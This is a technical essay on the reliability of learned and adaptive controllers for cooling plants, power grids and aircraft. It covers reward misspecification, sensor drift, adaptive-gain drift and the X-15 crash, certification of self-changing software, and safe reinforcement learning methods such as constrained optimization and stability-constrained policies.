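Average test results can hide large errors in rare conditions. Suppose a model's energy forecasts are off by 1% in ordinary weather and by 30% in extreme heat, which accounts for one in a thousand of its records. Its average error is only 1.03%. In a month when a fifth of the hours are extremely hot, the average error is 6.8%, and the large errors occur when cooling matters most.

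A reviewer can work out more in advance about how a fixed rule will behave than about how a learned controller will. The 50.2 Hz rule had one known output, so analysts could calculate its effect under conditions that had never occurred. A network with frozen weights also gives a definite output under such conditions, but a reviewer cannot work it out by reading the weights and has to think of the right conditions to test.

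The plant can also change. Luo and colleagues explain that scale and dirt make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and that cleaning restores its efficiency at once. After such changes, the same command in the same weather has a different effect.

A model can also fail in familiar conditions if its records never showed what the commands do. Suppose a plant's power follows

$$P = c + aL + bS$$

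where *L* is the cooling load and *S* is the chilled-water setpoint. If the old rules always held *S* at 44°F, the records cannot separate *c* from *b*, because they reveal only the sum *c* + 44*b*. A model with *c* = 300 and *b* = 0 fits exactly as well as one with *c* = 520 and *b* = −5. At 46°F the second model forecasts 10 kW less power, while the first forecasts no change and so gives a controller no reason to try it. Testing on records kept back from training does not help, because *S* is 44°F in those records as well.

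Luo and colleagues found early models that behaved like the first one. Their forecasts were accurate but did not change when the researchers reduced the number of chillers in the input from two to one. The team then wrote a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge and past data. Each test took a real moment from the records, changed one command, and compared the change in the forecast with what an engineer would expect. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model, and the team sometimes accepted less accurate forecasts to improve that score. Such tests make a learned model auditable, but only for relationships that engineers already understand.

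### Drifting sensors and impossible limits

Temperature sensors drift over time, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues' policy saved energy by setting one chiller to 47°F to offset a sensor that read 2°F too high. If a technician then corrected the sensor, the same setting would produce water 2°F above the 45°F limit. Daily retraining might be slow to fix this, since one day's records are only about 3% of a month's. A fixed setpoint of 45°F would have wasted energy before the correction by producing water at 43°F, but would have produced 45°F water afterward.

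Besides sensor drift, which is easy to miss, the team found some more obvious problems: missing values, stuck sensors, physically implausible readings, and sensors whose units did not match those in the written limits. Automatic checks caught many of these during operation, but the researchers noticed others only when they watched the policy closely or saw that the plant had removed it from control.

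The policy failed more predictably when its limits left it no permitted command. This can happen even if each limit is reasonable. Suppose one limit caps the water at 44°F on humid days and another prevents the setpoint from changing by more than 1°F at a time. If a humid spell begins while the setpoint is 46°F, no command satisfies both. Such conflicts were hard to find by reading the limits, because one of the real temperature limits depended on six other quantities, some of them sensor readings and the rest values the facility manager chose.

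In that situation, the plant went back to Trane's written rules, and an operator had to flip a switch before the policy could resume. This fits the definition of predictable failure better than the Virginia data centers did, because an engineer can list the failure and test it by giving the software contradictory limits and watching the plant switch to Trane's rules.

Limits that were merely too tight raised no alarm, and the policy kept running but saved less energy than it could have. The team found several such limits by comparing the policy's decisions with those of Trane's rules, which sometimes took actions the policy would have chosen if its limits had allowed them.

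### Rewards, feedback and slow decline

A reward is badly specified if a policy can score well by doing something its owners do not want. Luo and colleagues' reward counted only energy, so on its own it would have favored switching the plant off. The written limits had to cover everything else the owners cared about. If the limits omit something, a policy that searches 100,000 commands for the one that uses the least energy is likely to find a command that sacrifices it.

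A learned controller's search for better settings also tends to end at a limit, where measurement errors do more harm. Luo and colleagues describe periods when the policy raised the main supply temperature to the permitted 45°F. If the sensor for that temperature had read 2°F low, the policy could have delivered water at 47°F while every check passed. A fixed rule that held the chillers at 44°F by their own sensors would still have delivered 44°F water.

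A controller that retrains in service also affects what it learns next, because its own commands produce the new records. This corrects some errors but preserves others. If the model wrongly forecasts that running a third cooling tower will save power, the policy tries it and the metered power use reveals the error. If the model wrongly forecasts that the third tower will waste power, the policy avoids running it and so collects no data that would correct the forecast. Luo and colleagues' policy made only about 14 exploratory decisions a day to cover many combinations of settings and weather.

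When the policy breaks a limit badly enough to lose control of the plant, Trane's rules carry out the recovery. Training only on the policy's own records could therefore also leave out these recoveries.

A learned controller may also lose its advantage without breaking any limit. A 10% energy saving can shrink to 5% and then to nothing while rooms stay cool and no alarm sounds. The operator cannot detect this from the energy meter alone, because weather and occupancy change energy use by more than the lost saving, so the old rules have to keep running on some days for comparison. If daily energy use still has a standard deviation of 10% after a correction for weather, a difference of five percentage points takes about 32 days under each controller to reach twice its standard error, or about two months of alternate days. Fixed rules also decline unnoticed, as VivaCity's remark about neglected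 SCOOT systems suggests, but an engineer can compare their settings with the original design.

### Identical settings and shared models

Correlated failure means that many devices fail together for the same reason. If *N* devices each have a chance *p* of dropping out during a disturbance, and any two have a correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number *K* that drop out is

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = N\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

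If 1,000 3 MW sites each have a 1% chance of dropping out in a disturbance, the average loss is 30 MW whatever the correlation between them. If the sites fail independently, the standard deviation is about 9 MW, which would barely affect a grid. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 95 MW. With perfect correlation, one disturbance in 100 removes all 3,000 MW and the rest cause no loss. Testing one site can't distinguish these cases, because its chance of dropping out is 1% in all of them.

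The German inverters were almost perfectly correlated because they had the same threshold and measured the same frequency. Learned controllers installed by one vendor at many sites are less closely correlated. Different buildings have different readings and, if their networks retrain in service, different training data, so two of the vendor's policies may make different mistakes. But they could still share code, a flaw in the reward, a weather forecast, a faulty update or a cloud service. Suppose a vendor's software reduces demand by 100 kW in each of 1,000 buildings and its cloud service fails. Every building correctly returns to its written rules, and demand on the grid jumps by 100 MW.

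Planners can measure this risk more easily for fixed settings. In its 2014 study, ENTSO-E listed small generators by the frequency at which they would disconnect. It expected that about 8,200 MW would still disconnect at 50.2 Hz after the planned German and Italian repairs, and recommended a limit of about 6,000 MW. A learned policy may have no single threshold to list, so planners would have to run each site's model through the same heat wave or price spike, and repeat the test after retraining.

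The remedies are more alike. Germany gave different inverters different cut-off frequencies, and the trade magazine pv Europe reports that the older systems now switch off at different points. A vendor could likewise install updates at a few sites at a time and have buildings return to their old rules at different times.

### The record of incidents

The official investigation of the Iberian blackout involved 49 experts from grid operators and regulators and took most of a year. Public accounts of trouble with learned controllers come mainly from the teams that ran them. Luo and colleagues mention that the plant sometimes took control away from their policy, but do not say how often. A policy that overheats one building for an afternoon would not prompt an official inquiry, so a short list of public incidents would be weak evidence that learned controllers are safe.

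Learned controllers have also had much less time to fail. Mulayim and colleagues counted only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes. The 315,000 German inverters together ran for more than 7,000 times as long in a single day. Google's cooling software has run for far longer than the home trials, but Google decides which failures to publish.

Nearly all grid equipment follows fixed rules, so nearly all grid failures involve them. The long list of these failures therefore doesn't show that fixed rules fail more often than learned controllers. A fair comparison would need failure rates per hour of operation on similar tasks.

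Some failures reported in trials have little to do with learning. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial test building where controllers often failed because of communication errors between software systems. An engineer can test for these by cutting the connection. Failures specific to learning are less likely to appear in an incident log, because a model that doesn't respond to its commands sets off no alarm.

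## Controllers that adapt while running

An adaptive controller adjusts itself from second to second, whereas daily retraining changes a controller overnight. Aircraft designers wanted adaptive controllers in the 1950s because a tail surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air does almost nothing near the edge of space. A feedback gain that suits one of these conditions can make the aircraft sluggish or unstable in the other.

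The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, met both conditions within a flight of about 12 minutes. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost zero to about 1,900 pounds per square foot. The Air Force commissioned a "self-adaptive" controller in 1959. It first flew on the third X-15 in December 1961, before most of the mathematics for proving an adaptive loop stable had been developed.

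### A gain that can only rise

The simplest adaptive law takes two lines. Let *x* be the deviation of some quantity from its setpoint, and suppose the plant obeys

$$x' = ax + u$$

where the prime means rate of change, *u* is the control signal and *a* is an unknown constant. If *a* is positive, a deviation left alone grows. The controller applies *u* = −*kx*, which gives *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*, so the deviation shrinks once the gain *k* exceeds *a*. Since the engineer does not know *a*, the controller keeps raising *k* as long as it measures a deviation:

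$$k' = \gamma x^2$$

The constant γ sets how fast it adapts. To prove that this works, take a quantity that behaves like stored energy, known as a Lyapunov function:

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-a-m)^2}{2\gamma}$$

Here *m* is any positive constant. It appears only in the proof, and the controller never needs it. Differentiating *V* and substituting the two laws gives

$$V' = (a-k)x^2 + (k-a-m)x^2 = -mx^2$$

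*V* therefore never increases, so *x* and *k* stay bounded. *V* also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of *x*² over all time is finite. Because *x* cannot change arbitrarily fast, it must converge to zero.

Suppose *a* = 1 and γ = 1, and the loop starts with *x* = 1 and *k* = 0. The deviation grows to 1.41 while *k* is below 1, then shrinks towards zero as *k* levels off at 2.41. This final value doesn't identify *a*, because it depends on the starting deviation; starting at 10 would have left *k* at about 11. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, stress that good control is possible without "persistent excitation", meaning signals that vary enough to tell the parameters apart, but finding the true parameters requires it. The cooling records in which the water setpoint never moved from 44°F lacked this excitation.

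The flaw is that *k* never falls, because *x*² is never negative. Suppose 60 Hz mains hum adds a root-mean-square error of 0.1 to the sensor reading. The loop is too slow to cancel the hum, so the controller goes on measuring a deviation after the real one has gone, and *k* rises by 0.01 a second, which engineers call parameter drift. In the ideal plant this would do no harm, since a higher gain only makes *x* settle faster. But real actuators respond late, and if the actuator adds two lags of 0.1 seconds each, the loop is stable only while *k* is between 1 and 16.2. Starting from 2.41, the gain passes 16.2 after about 23 minutes, and the loop becomes unstable although nothing in the plant has changed.

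### Rohrs's counterexamples

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that drift affected much more elaborate algorithms, including several with published stability proofs. The proofs required the designer to know the plant's structure, though not its parameter values. This included its relative degree, roughly the number of lags between the control signal and the output.

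The team's test plant broke that assumption slightly:

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u$$

Here *s* stands for differentiation. The controller's design accounted for only the first factor. An engineer could reasonably leave out the second, a well-damped response about 15 times faster. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output, to make the plant behave like a simple model, 3/(*s* + 3).

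In one simulation, Rohrs and colleagues held the command at 2 and added a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8*t* to the output. The feedback gain started at a magnitude of 0.65, and the loop would have been stable with the gain fixed at any magnitude from there to about 17. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but the gain kept growing until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. The time to failure varies with the inverse square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time but does not prevent the failure.

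A second group of simulations failed because corrections came at the wrong time. At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles a second, the loop's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error. A command containing a sine wave of that frequency made the loop unstable, while a slightly larger sine wave at half the frequency did not. Designers can keep such frequencies out of the commands but not out of the disturbances.

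Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. When a journal published the work as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), the editor noted that it had already "spurred much discussion" and added a commentary by Karl Åström. The simulations used large signals, partly so that failures would appear within a reasonable time. The size of the signals affects how soon an unmodified algorithm would fail in practice, but it does not make the proofs valid.

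### Repairs and their costs

The usual repairs alter the adaptation law so that small, lasting errors cannot push the gain up forever. Each can be tried on the one-line law with the 60 Hz hum:

| Repair | Changed law | Effect and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Adapt only when the measured deviation exceeds 0.2 | The hum, which peaks at 0.14, no longer moves *k*, but noise above 0.2 restarts the drift |
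| Leakage | *k*′ = *x*² − 0.005*k* | *k* levels off at 2. Without the hum it leaks down to 1, and *x* settles near 0.07 instead of zero |
| Projection | Stop raising *k* at 10 | *k* stays well below 16.2, but the engineer must know that 10 is enough for any likely *a* and safe for the real actuator |

Projection is the easiest of these to audit because its limit on the gain is a written number that a reviewer can test. It still needs a proof, since a loop that is stable at every fixed gain in a range can become unstable while the gain changes within that range. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that, for plants with a single state, projection keeps all signals bounded under any command for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's. Bounded signals can still be large, so an engineer has to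 check how far they can swing.

L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, quickly estimates everything its model misses, then filters the fast components out of the correction before it reaches the actuator. This lets the designer speed up the estimation without exciting the neglected dynamics. In flight tests based on Rohrs's example, an L1 controller kept a small unmanned aircraft's control loop stable when engineers added such dynamics.

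Critics object that an L1 controller may hardly be adaptive at all. Write the plant as *x*′ = −*bx* + *u* + *d*, where −*bx* is the behavior the designer wants and *d* is everything else. If the estimate of *d* were instantaneous and the filter cut off at frequency ω, the control signal would obey

$$u' = \omega(-d-u) = -\omega(x' + bx), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = -\omega x - \omega b\int x\,dt$$

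apart from a constant set by the starting values. This is an ordinary PI controller, the familiar PID loop without its derivative term, and its gains are fixed. Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley argued in 2014 that L1 control always converges to such a controller and performs no better. Other critics pointed out that the filter itself can worsen tracking and that very fast estimation is hard to compute reliably. The first objection is damaging if the aim is to outperform a fixed rule. For a reviewer, though, resemblance to a PI controller is a convenience, because standard methods then give its stability margins. An owner should ask for a comparison with a well-tuned PI loop before paying for the extra software.

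According to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), robust designs came soon after Rohrs's example, and adaptive control is now widely used in industry. But the poll reported by Samad and colleagues showed that adaptive control has a more modest reputation among practitioners.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15's system predated these repairs and worked differently. It raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered the gain if the oscillation grew too large. The designers did not need an accurate model of the aircraft or air-pressure readings to choose the gains.

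The X-15 with the adaptive control system flew 65 times. NASA compared its pilot ratings with those for the other two X-15s, which had conventional fixed-gain systems, and found little difference in most phases of flight. The fixed systems damped the aircraft's swings well enough that pilots didn't notice the damping varied. The adaptive system was clearly better in thin air, especially during re-entry, when it removed most of the oscillation before the aerodynamic forces built up.

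It also hid information from pilots. The system compensated for changes in trim and airspeed that they would normally feel through the stick, and losing these cues made them uncomfortable. They also generally failed to notice electronic faults in flight, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. An adaptive controller in a cooling plant could likewise mask a fouling chiller until the controller had no capacity left to compensate.

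NASA found the gain was away from its intended value most of the time. Electrical noise and pilot commands could drive it too low. Slack in the mechanical linkage could leave it too high, because the slack absorbed small oscillations and the gain changer did not detect them. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll after pitch commands used up all the available movement of the tail surfaces.

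On November 15, 1967, the third X-15 entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*). The trouble had begun a minute after launch, when the motor of a newly added experiment started arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs what followed. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while ground control repeatedly told him that the flight looked good. He reported a spin at 10:34:01. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down in a steep dive. At 10:34:37 the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds later the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

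Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing precipitated the accident and that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also conclude that ground control could very probably have saved the flight by aborting it, and that switching off the adaptive system would probably have prevented the oscillation. The system was therefore the last of several causes. But engineers had known that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain, and its design allowed a fault in the controller to interfere with the pilot's control. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Because there have been so few such vehicles, this is weak evidence about the rate of failure.

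Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the accident by cutting the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft went out of control under their model of the original controller but recovered under a modern adaptive one. They also claim that every flight in the program would have ended safely with modern controllers, but one simulated failure cannot establish that. In the actual accident, the disturbance was electrical noise that lasted under three minutes, and the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the pilot's recovery from the spin.

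Jeb Orr, who worked on the accident review, says that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation (NASA, 2015). Describing-function analysis, an older pencil-and-paper technique, predicts when a loop with limits and slack will oscillate, and engineers could have used it in the 1960s.

### Flight tests on the F-15 and F/A-18

NASA returned to adaptive flight control mainly to help damaged aircraft. In the 2000s it flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that added corrections to a conventional controller and changed its own weights in flight. In one series of tests, software froze a tail surface to simulate a failure, and pilots tried to fly in formation with the adaptation on and off. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but that in roll the pilots tended to fall into oscillations,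 with each correction overshooting the last.

NASA later tested adaptive controllers on an F/A-18 to help make aircraft safer after structural damage or the failure of a control surface (Pavlock, Larson and Less). A NASA team led by Jacob Schaefer compared three adaptive controllers of increasing complexity with a good non-adaptive one. When a simulated fault made roll commands also pitch the nose, pilots rated the non-adaptive controller at Level 2 (flyable, with deficiencies) and the most complex adaptive one at Level 1 (satisfactory). Performance generally improved with complexity, but each addition gave engineers more to verify.

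In 2013 NASA used the same type of aircraft to test a more cautious design for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller provides the basic control, and an adaptive law raises its gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted vibration appears. The F/A-18 imitated the rocket's slow pitching motion through more than 100 trajectories, both normal and extreme. NASA acknowledges that if there were no uncertainty about the vehicle or its surroundings, engineers could optimize a fixed controller before flight and would not need adaptation. It chose a simple adaptive law whose behavior engineers could relate to classical stability margins.

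These programs measured pilots' ratings and the aircraft's response to faults engineers had chosen. They give good evidence that adaptation can help after such faults, but they don't show how often it would do harm in years of ordinary service. Thompson and Welsh gave a similar caveat in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* about NASA's earlier flights, where every adaptive system was an experiment or a prototype.

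### Approving software that changes itself

Regulators approve flight software largely on the basis of written requirements, tests against them, and measurements of which code the tests exercised. This evidence is relevant only if the software behaves in flight as it did in testing. An adaptive controller can behave differently because the numbers that determine its behavior change as it runs, even though its code stays the same.

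Code coverage is weak evidence that an adaptive controller works. The law *k*′ = γ*x*² takes one line of code, so a one-second test can reach 100% coverage, but the failure in the example appears after 23 minutes. A longer test would catch that failure, but others may depend on a particular history of noise, commands and faults. A controller with ten adjustable gains, each with only ten distinguishable values, has ten billion possible combinations, and two aircraft that left the factory identical may soon have different gains.

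Requirements are also harder to write. An engineer can require a fixed gain to equal 2.4, but the right value of an adaptive gain depends on a quantity nobody knows in advance. So the requirement has to describe the outcome, for example that deviations die out within five seconds and that *k* never exceeds 10.

Honeywell engineers reached much the same view in a 2013 study for NASA. They argued that the main problem is writing complete high-level requirements and constraints for the whole system. They proposed supplementing tests with mathematical models and formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every permitted gain instead of checking only a few. In 2015 Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT, also working for NASA, surveyed the certification gaps for different types of adaptive and intelligent software. In a 2016 study for the Federal Aviation Administration,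 Honeywell attributed the slow adoption of adaptive systems in aircraft to uncertainty about how to verify them. That uncertainty remains, and current aviation guidance on machine learning concentrates on models that developers freeze before service.

Gain scheduling avoids most of the difficulty. Engineers divide the range of flight conditions into, say, ten speeds and ten altitudes, choose a gain for each of the 100 combinations, and have the software interpolate between them. The table is fixed in advance, like ASHRAE's sliding threshold for starting a second chiller, so a reviewer can test every entry and the transitions between entries.

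A gain schedule is a table that sets a controller's gains from measurements its designers chose, such as airspeed, and it responds to nothing else. If a wing is damaged, the table still supplies the gain for an intact aircraft at that speed, and a faulty airspeed sensor makes it supply the wrong gain. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky therefore add an adaptive correction to a scheduled controller in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, and prove that all signals stay bounded if the commands change slowly enough. Because the schedule handles foreseeable changes, the adaptive part has less to correct, which makes tight limits on it more practical.

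For most infrastructure, testing each controller update before use is easier than letting the controller adapt while running. A damaged aircraft may need new gains within seconds, but a chiller fouls over months. The chiller's controller can propose new parameters from recent data, and engineers can run a standard set of tests on them before the plant uses them. Luo and colleagues already had such tests for their retrained networks. Each approved version stays fixed until the next update, and waiting a day or a week for that update does little harm. Adaptation in the live loop is worth the extra proof it requires only where the plant can change faster than people can test an update, as a grid may after losing several lines.

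### Adding reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can find good strategies for complex tasks, but it seldom comes with a proof like the one for the simple adaptive law. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that reinforcement learning's objective is an average over many possible disturbances, which developers estimate by sampling. A policy can score well on that average and still be unstable in a case the samples missed. Training a network to supply a Lyapunov function *V* does not fully solve this, because even a small region where *V* rises can invalidate the proof.

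One compromise, proposed by Annaswamy and colleagues in 2023, combines an outer loop that uses a policy trained in advance on a nominal model with an inner adaptive loop that corrects for differences between that model and the real system. They proved stability for certain types of plant and tested the method on a simulated small drone landing on a moving platform. The outer and inner loops resemble supervisory and regulatory layers, except that the inner loop changes its own gains.

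Another option is to let only part of a network adapt. If the controller adjusts only the last layer's weights, the unknown numbers enter the equations linearly, as *a* does in the simple plant, and a quadratic *V* can still work. Adjusting the hidden layers as well makes a proof very difficult. Caltech's Neural-Fly, published in 2022, uses this division to fly a drone in strong wind. Its developers trained the network beforehand on 12 minutes of flight data, and in flight the controller adapts only the coefficients that combine the network's outputs.

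A larger network may be more accurate without being safer. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of adaptive controllers as long as the model's error stays below a threshold. Adding layers or neurons can reduce the error, but it can also make the model's output more sensitive to small changes, which lowers the threshold. Suppose a small network has an error of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.08. A larger one might have an error of 0.02, but if its threshold fell to 0.01, the proof would not cover it.

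## Safe reinforcement learning

A policy trained on reward alone may overheat a room or overload a line, so safe reinforcement learning adds limits. Developers can impose them during training or at run time, when a separate program checks each action. Limits set in training usually hold only on average, while a run-time check can enforce them at every step, but only if its model of the plant is good enough.

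### A budget for violations

The usual starting point for training is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost *c* to each step, such as 1 for an hour above a temperature limit and 0 otherwise, and gives the policy a budget *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Write *J<sub>R</sub>* for the expected reward and *J<sub>C</sub>* for the expected cost. The Lagrangian method replaces the budget with a price λ, which cannot be negative, and maximizes

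$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price λ and adjusting λ, which rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose policy A saves $40,000 a year but leaves a building too hot for 30 hours, policy B saves $30,000 with 5 hot hours, and the budget is 9 hot hours. Ignoring the discount, A scores higher until λ passes $400 an hour, then B does. Using a fixed penalty in the reward, like the price on heat that Zhan and colleagues used in server rooms, is equivalent to choosing λ by hand and never adjusting it.

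The price can take many updates to settle, and the policy may be far over budget in the meantime. Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the policy within budget throughout training. Each update estimates how small changes in the network's weights would alter the reward and the cost, then makes the change with the largest estimated gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within *d*. A policy that uses 8 hours of a 9-hour budget can therefore add about one hour in the next update. The method also limits how far the policy can move in each update, because the estimates are accurate only for small changes. They come from sampled runs, so the true cost can still exceed the budget.

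Results on power grids show how hard such training can be. *RL2Grid* tested a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used training method, on a simulated grid with 14 substations. One set of agents had to avoid unmet demand and isolated sections of the grid, and another had a limit on line overloads. The constrained agents controlled the grid poorly and had worse overloads than unconstrained agents. The researchers suspect that the constraints made it harder for the agents to learn to run the grid. Adding a written rule to ordinary PPO, so that the software left the grid alone while every line was below 95% of its capacity, helped much more. It kept the grid running for 99% of a simulated month, up from 74%.

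Newer methods have fewer reported violations, but still some. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), the learned controller reduced the voltage violation ratio from between 1.5% and 4.3%, depending on the month, to below 0.5%. If that ratio is a share of hours, 0.5% is about 44 hours a year. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) shows that stricter compliance can increase power losses. The two methods with the lowest power losses in training were freer to try actions that sometimes broke voltage limits. A version in which people corrected some actions lost slightly more power but broke the limits much less often.

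### What an average permits

A limit on average cost is a weak safeguard even if training meets it exactly. A policy that keeps a building below its temperature limit for 99.9% of the year still exceeds the limit for nearly nine hours, which may all fall in one heat wave. The cost in the example also counts hours, not degrees, so an hour at 28°C counts the same as an hour at 40°C.

A limit on the average can also allow bad years. Under the 9-hour budget, policy B is allowed and policy A is not, but choosing A at random with a probability of 16% and B otherwise averages exactly 9 hot hours. This mixture saves $31,600 on average, more than B alone, so it is a better solution to the constrained problem. However, the building would overheat for 30 hours in about one year out of six.

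Setting the budget to zero closes these loopholes, because costs that are never negative can add up to zero only if each one is zero. *RL2Grid* does this for supply failures. But λ can then never fall, like the simple adaptive gain that only rose, so a few unlucky runs early in training can leave λ so high that the policy learns little except to avoid the cost.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step, given the current state *s*:

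$$\Pr\big(T_{t+1} \le 27\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C} \mid s_t\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

With ε at 0.1% and hourly steps, the building could still average nearly nine hot hours a year. But the limit now applies separately in every hour, so a 100-hour heat wave could add at most 0.1 hot hours on average. This protection requires a good estimate of how often large forecast errors occur in unusual weather. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the controller has to aim about 1.5°C below the limit. If the standard deviation doubles in a heat wave and the controller keeps the same margin, the chance of a violation rises from 0.1% to about 6%.

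A worst-case constraint requires the controller to respect the limit for every disturbance within a stated bound, such as a heat load up to 10 kW above the forecast. It does not use probabilities. The controller must therefore provide extra cooling on every ordinary day to prepare for a rare surge, and the guarantee does not cover a surge of 11 kW.

### Pessimism about untried actions

Offline RL learns from past records and tends to overrate settings they don't cover, so it needs a different kind of caution. Suppose many settings are worth 10, but the records cover only one. The network's estimate for that setting will be close to 10, while its estimates for the others may range from 5 to 15, and training picks the highest. Training also uses that estimate to calculate the estimates for earlier steps, so the overestimate spreads to them.

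Pessimistic methods would score an untried setting near the bottom of its range, at 5, so that the familiar one is chosen. Zhan and colleagues describe three common approaches: keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, lowering the value of unfamiliar ones, and learning values only from actions that appear in the records. They warn that all three can be too conservative. If the old controller held most settings constant, a strictly pessimistic policy can do little except copy it and so saves nothing.

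A pessimistic method also needs a separate temperature limit. If the old controller often let a room run slightly too hot, the settings responsible are common in its data, so the method won't lower their estimated value for being unfamiliar.

### Stability for any weights

Developers can sometimes restrict a policy's mathematical form so that one safety property holds whatever weights training produces. The clearest examples come from local electricity distribution networks, where solar inverters can correct the voltage by adjusting their reactive power.

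Let *v* be the deviation of the voltage at one bus from its target. At each step the inverter changes its reactive power by an amount *u*(*v*), which moves the voltage in proportion to a line constant *x*:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - x\,u(v_t)$$

Suppose *x* is 0.5 and the response is a straight line, *u* = *kv*. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.5*k*. If *k* is 1, the deviation halves at each step. If *k* is 5, the multiplier is −1.5, so a 1% deviation becomes −1.5%, then 2.25%, and the voltage swings more and more widely. The loop is stable for any *k* between 0 and 4.

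The same holds for any curve *u* that passes through zero and whose slope always lies between 0 and 4, because *u*(*v*) then lies between 0 and 4 times *v*, so every step shrinks the deviation. Training can choose any such curve. In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) extended this to many buses, each with its own slope limit, and proved that the voltages return to their targets after small disturbances. Their network builds each curve from straight pieces, and the software caps the slope of every piece.

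The method was tested on a simulated network with 33 buses. Without the slope limits, training converged but produced a controller that made the voltage oscillate widely. The controllers with slope limits were stable and had an average cost of 0.36, 18% lower than the 0.44 for the best straight-line rule. A single slope limit shared by all the buses gave 0.38, so a needlessly strict guarantee lost about a quarter of the improvement.

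The guarantee depends on the line constants, which Cui and colleagues assume the designer knows. They point out that utilities can estimate these constants from smart-meter data. The controllers need no live communication. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses a similar network to control grid frequency.

Requiring every bus to lower its reactive power as its own voltage rises rules out some good responses. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, relax this by letting controllers share measurements and requiring only that they meet the condition together. For any two sets of voltages *v* and *v*′, the reactive power targets φ must satisfy

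$$\sum_i \big(\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(v')\big)\,(v_i-v_i') \le 0$$

One bus can then respond in the "wrong" direction if others compensate. At each step, each inverter moves only a fraction of the way to its target. The proof requires this fraction to be below 2/(1 + *L*²‖*X*‖²), where *L* is the steepest response and ‖*X*‖ measures how strongly reactive power moves the voltages. If *L*‖*X*‖ is 3, the fraction must be below 0.2, so the guarantee also slows the controller.

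Yuan and colleagues trained the controllers to copy the answers of a conventional optimizer, without reinforcement learning, and tested them on a model of the campus grid at the University of California, San Diego. Over one simulated day, the combined cost of voltage deviations and power losses fell by 67.5% when the 13 controllers used only local readings and by 70.6% when they shared all their readings. The optimizer itself reduced the cost by 80.8%. The team attributes the gap partly to missing readings from other buses and partly to the stability condition. Errors of 1% in the voltage readings raised the cost by less than half a percent.

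The stability guarantee is limited. The proof uses a linear approximation of the grid, so on the real grid it covers only small enough disturbances, and how small is not yet known. It also leaves out the clipping that keeps each inverter within its rating. The method sets no voltage limits, so a stable voltage can settle outside its legal range or leave that range briefly before settling, and a controller of this kind still needs something to enforce the limits.

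### Shields

A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it if it could lead to a broken limit. A shield is a filter for systems with a finite list of states. The engineer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For a side street that must never wait more than 90 seconds at a red light, the requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(w \le 90)$$

where *w* is the wait and **G** means "at every moment from now on".

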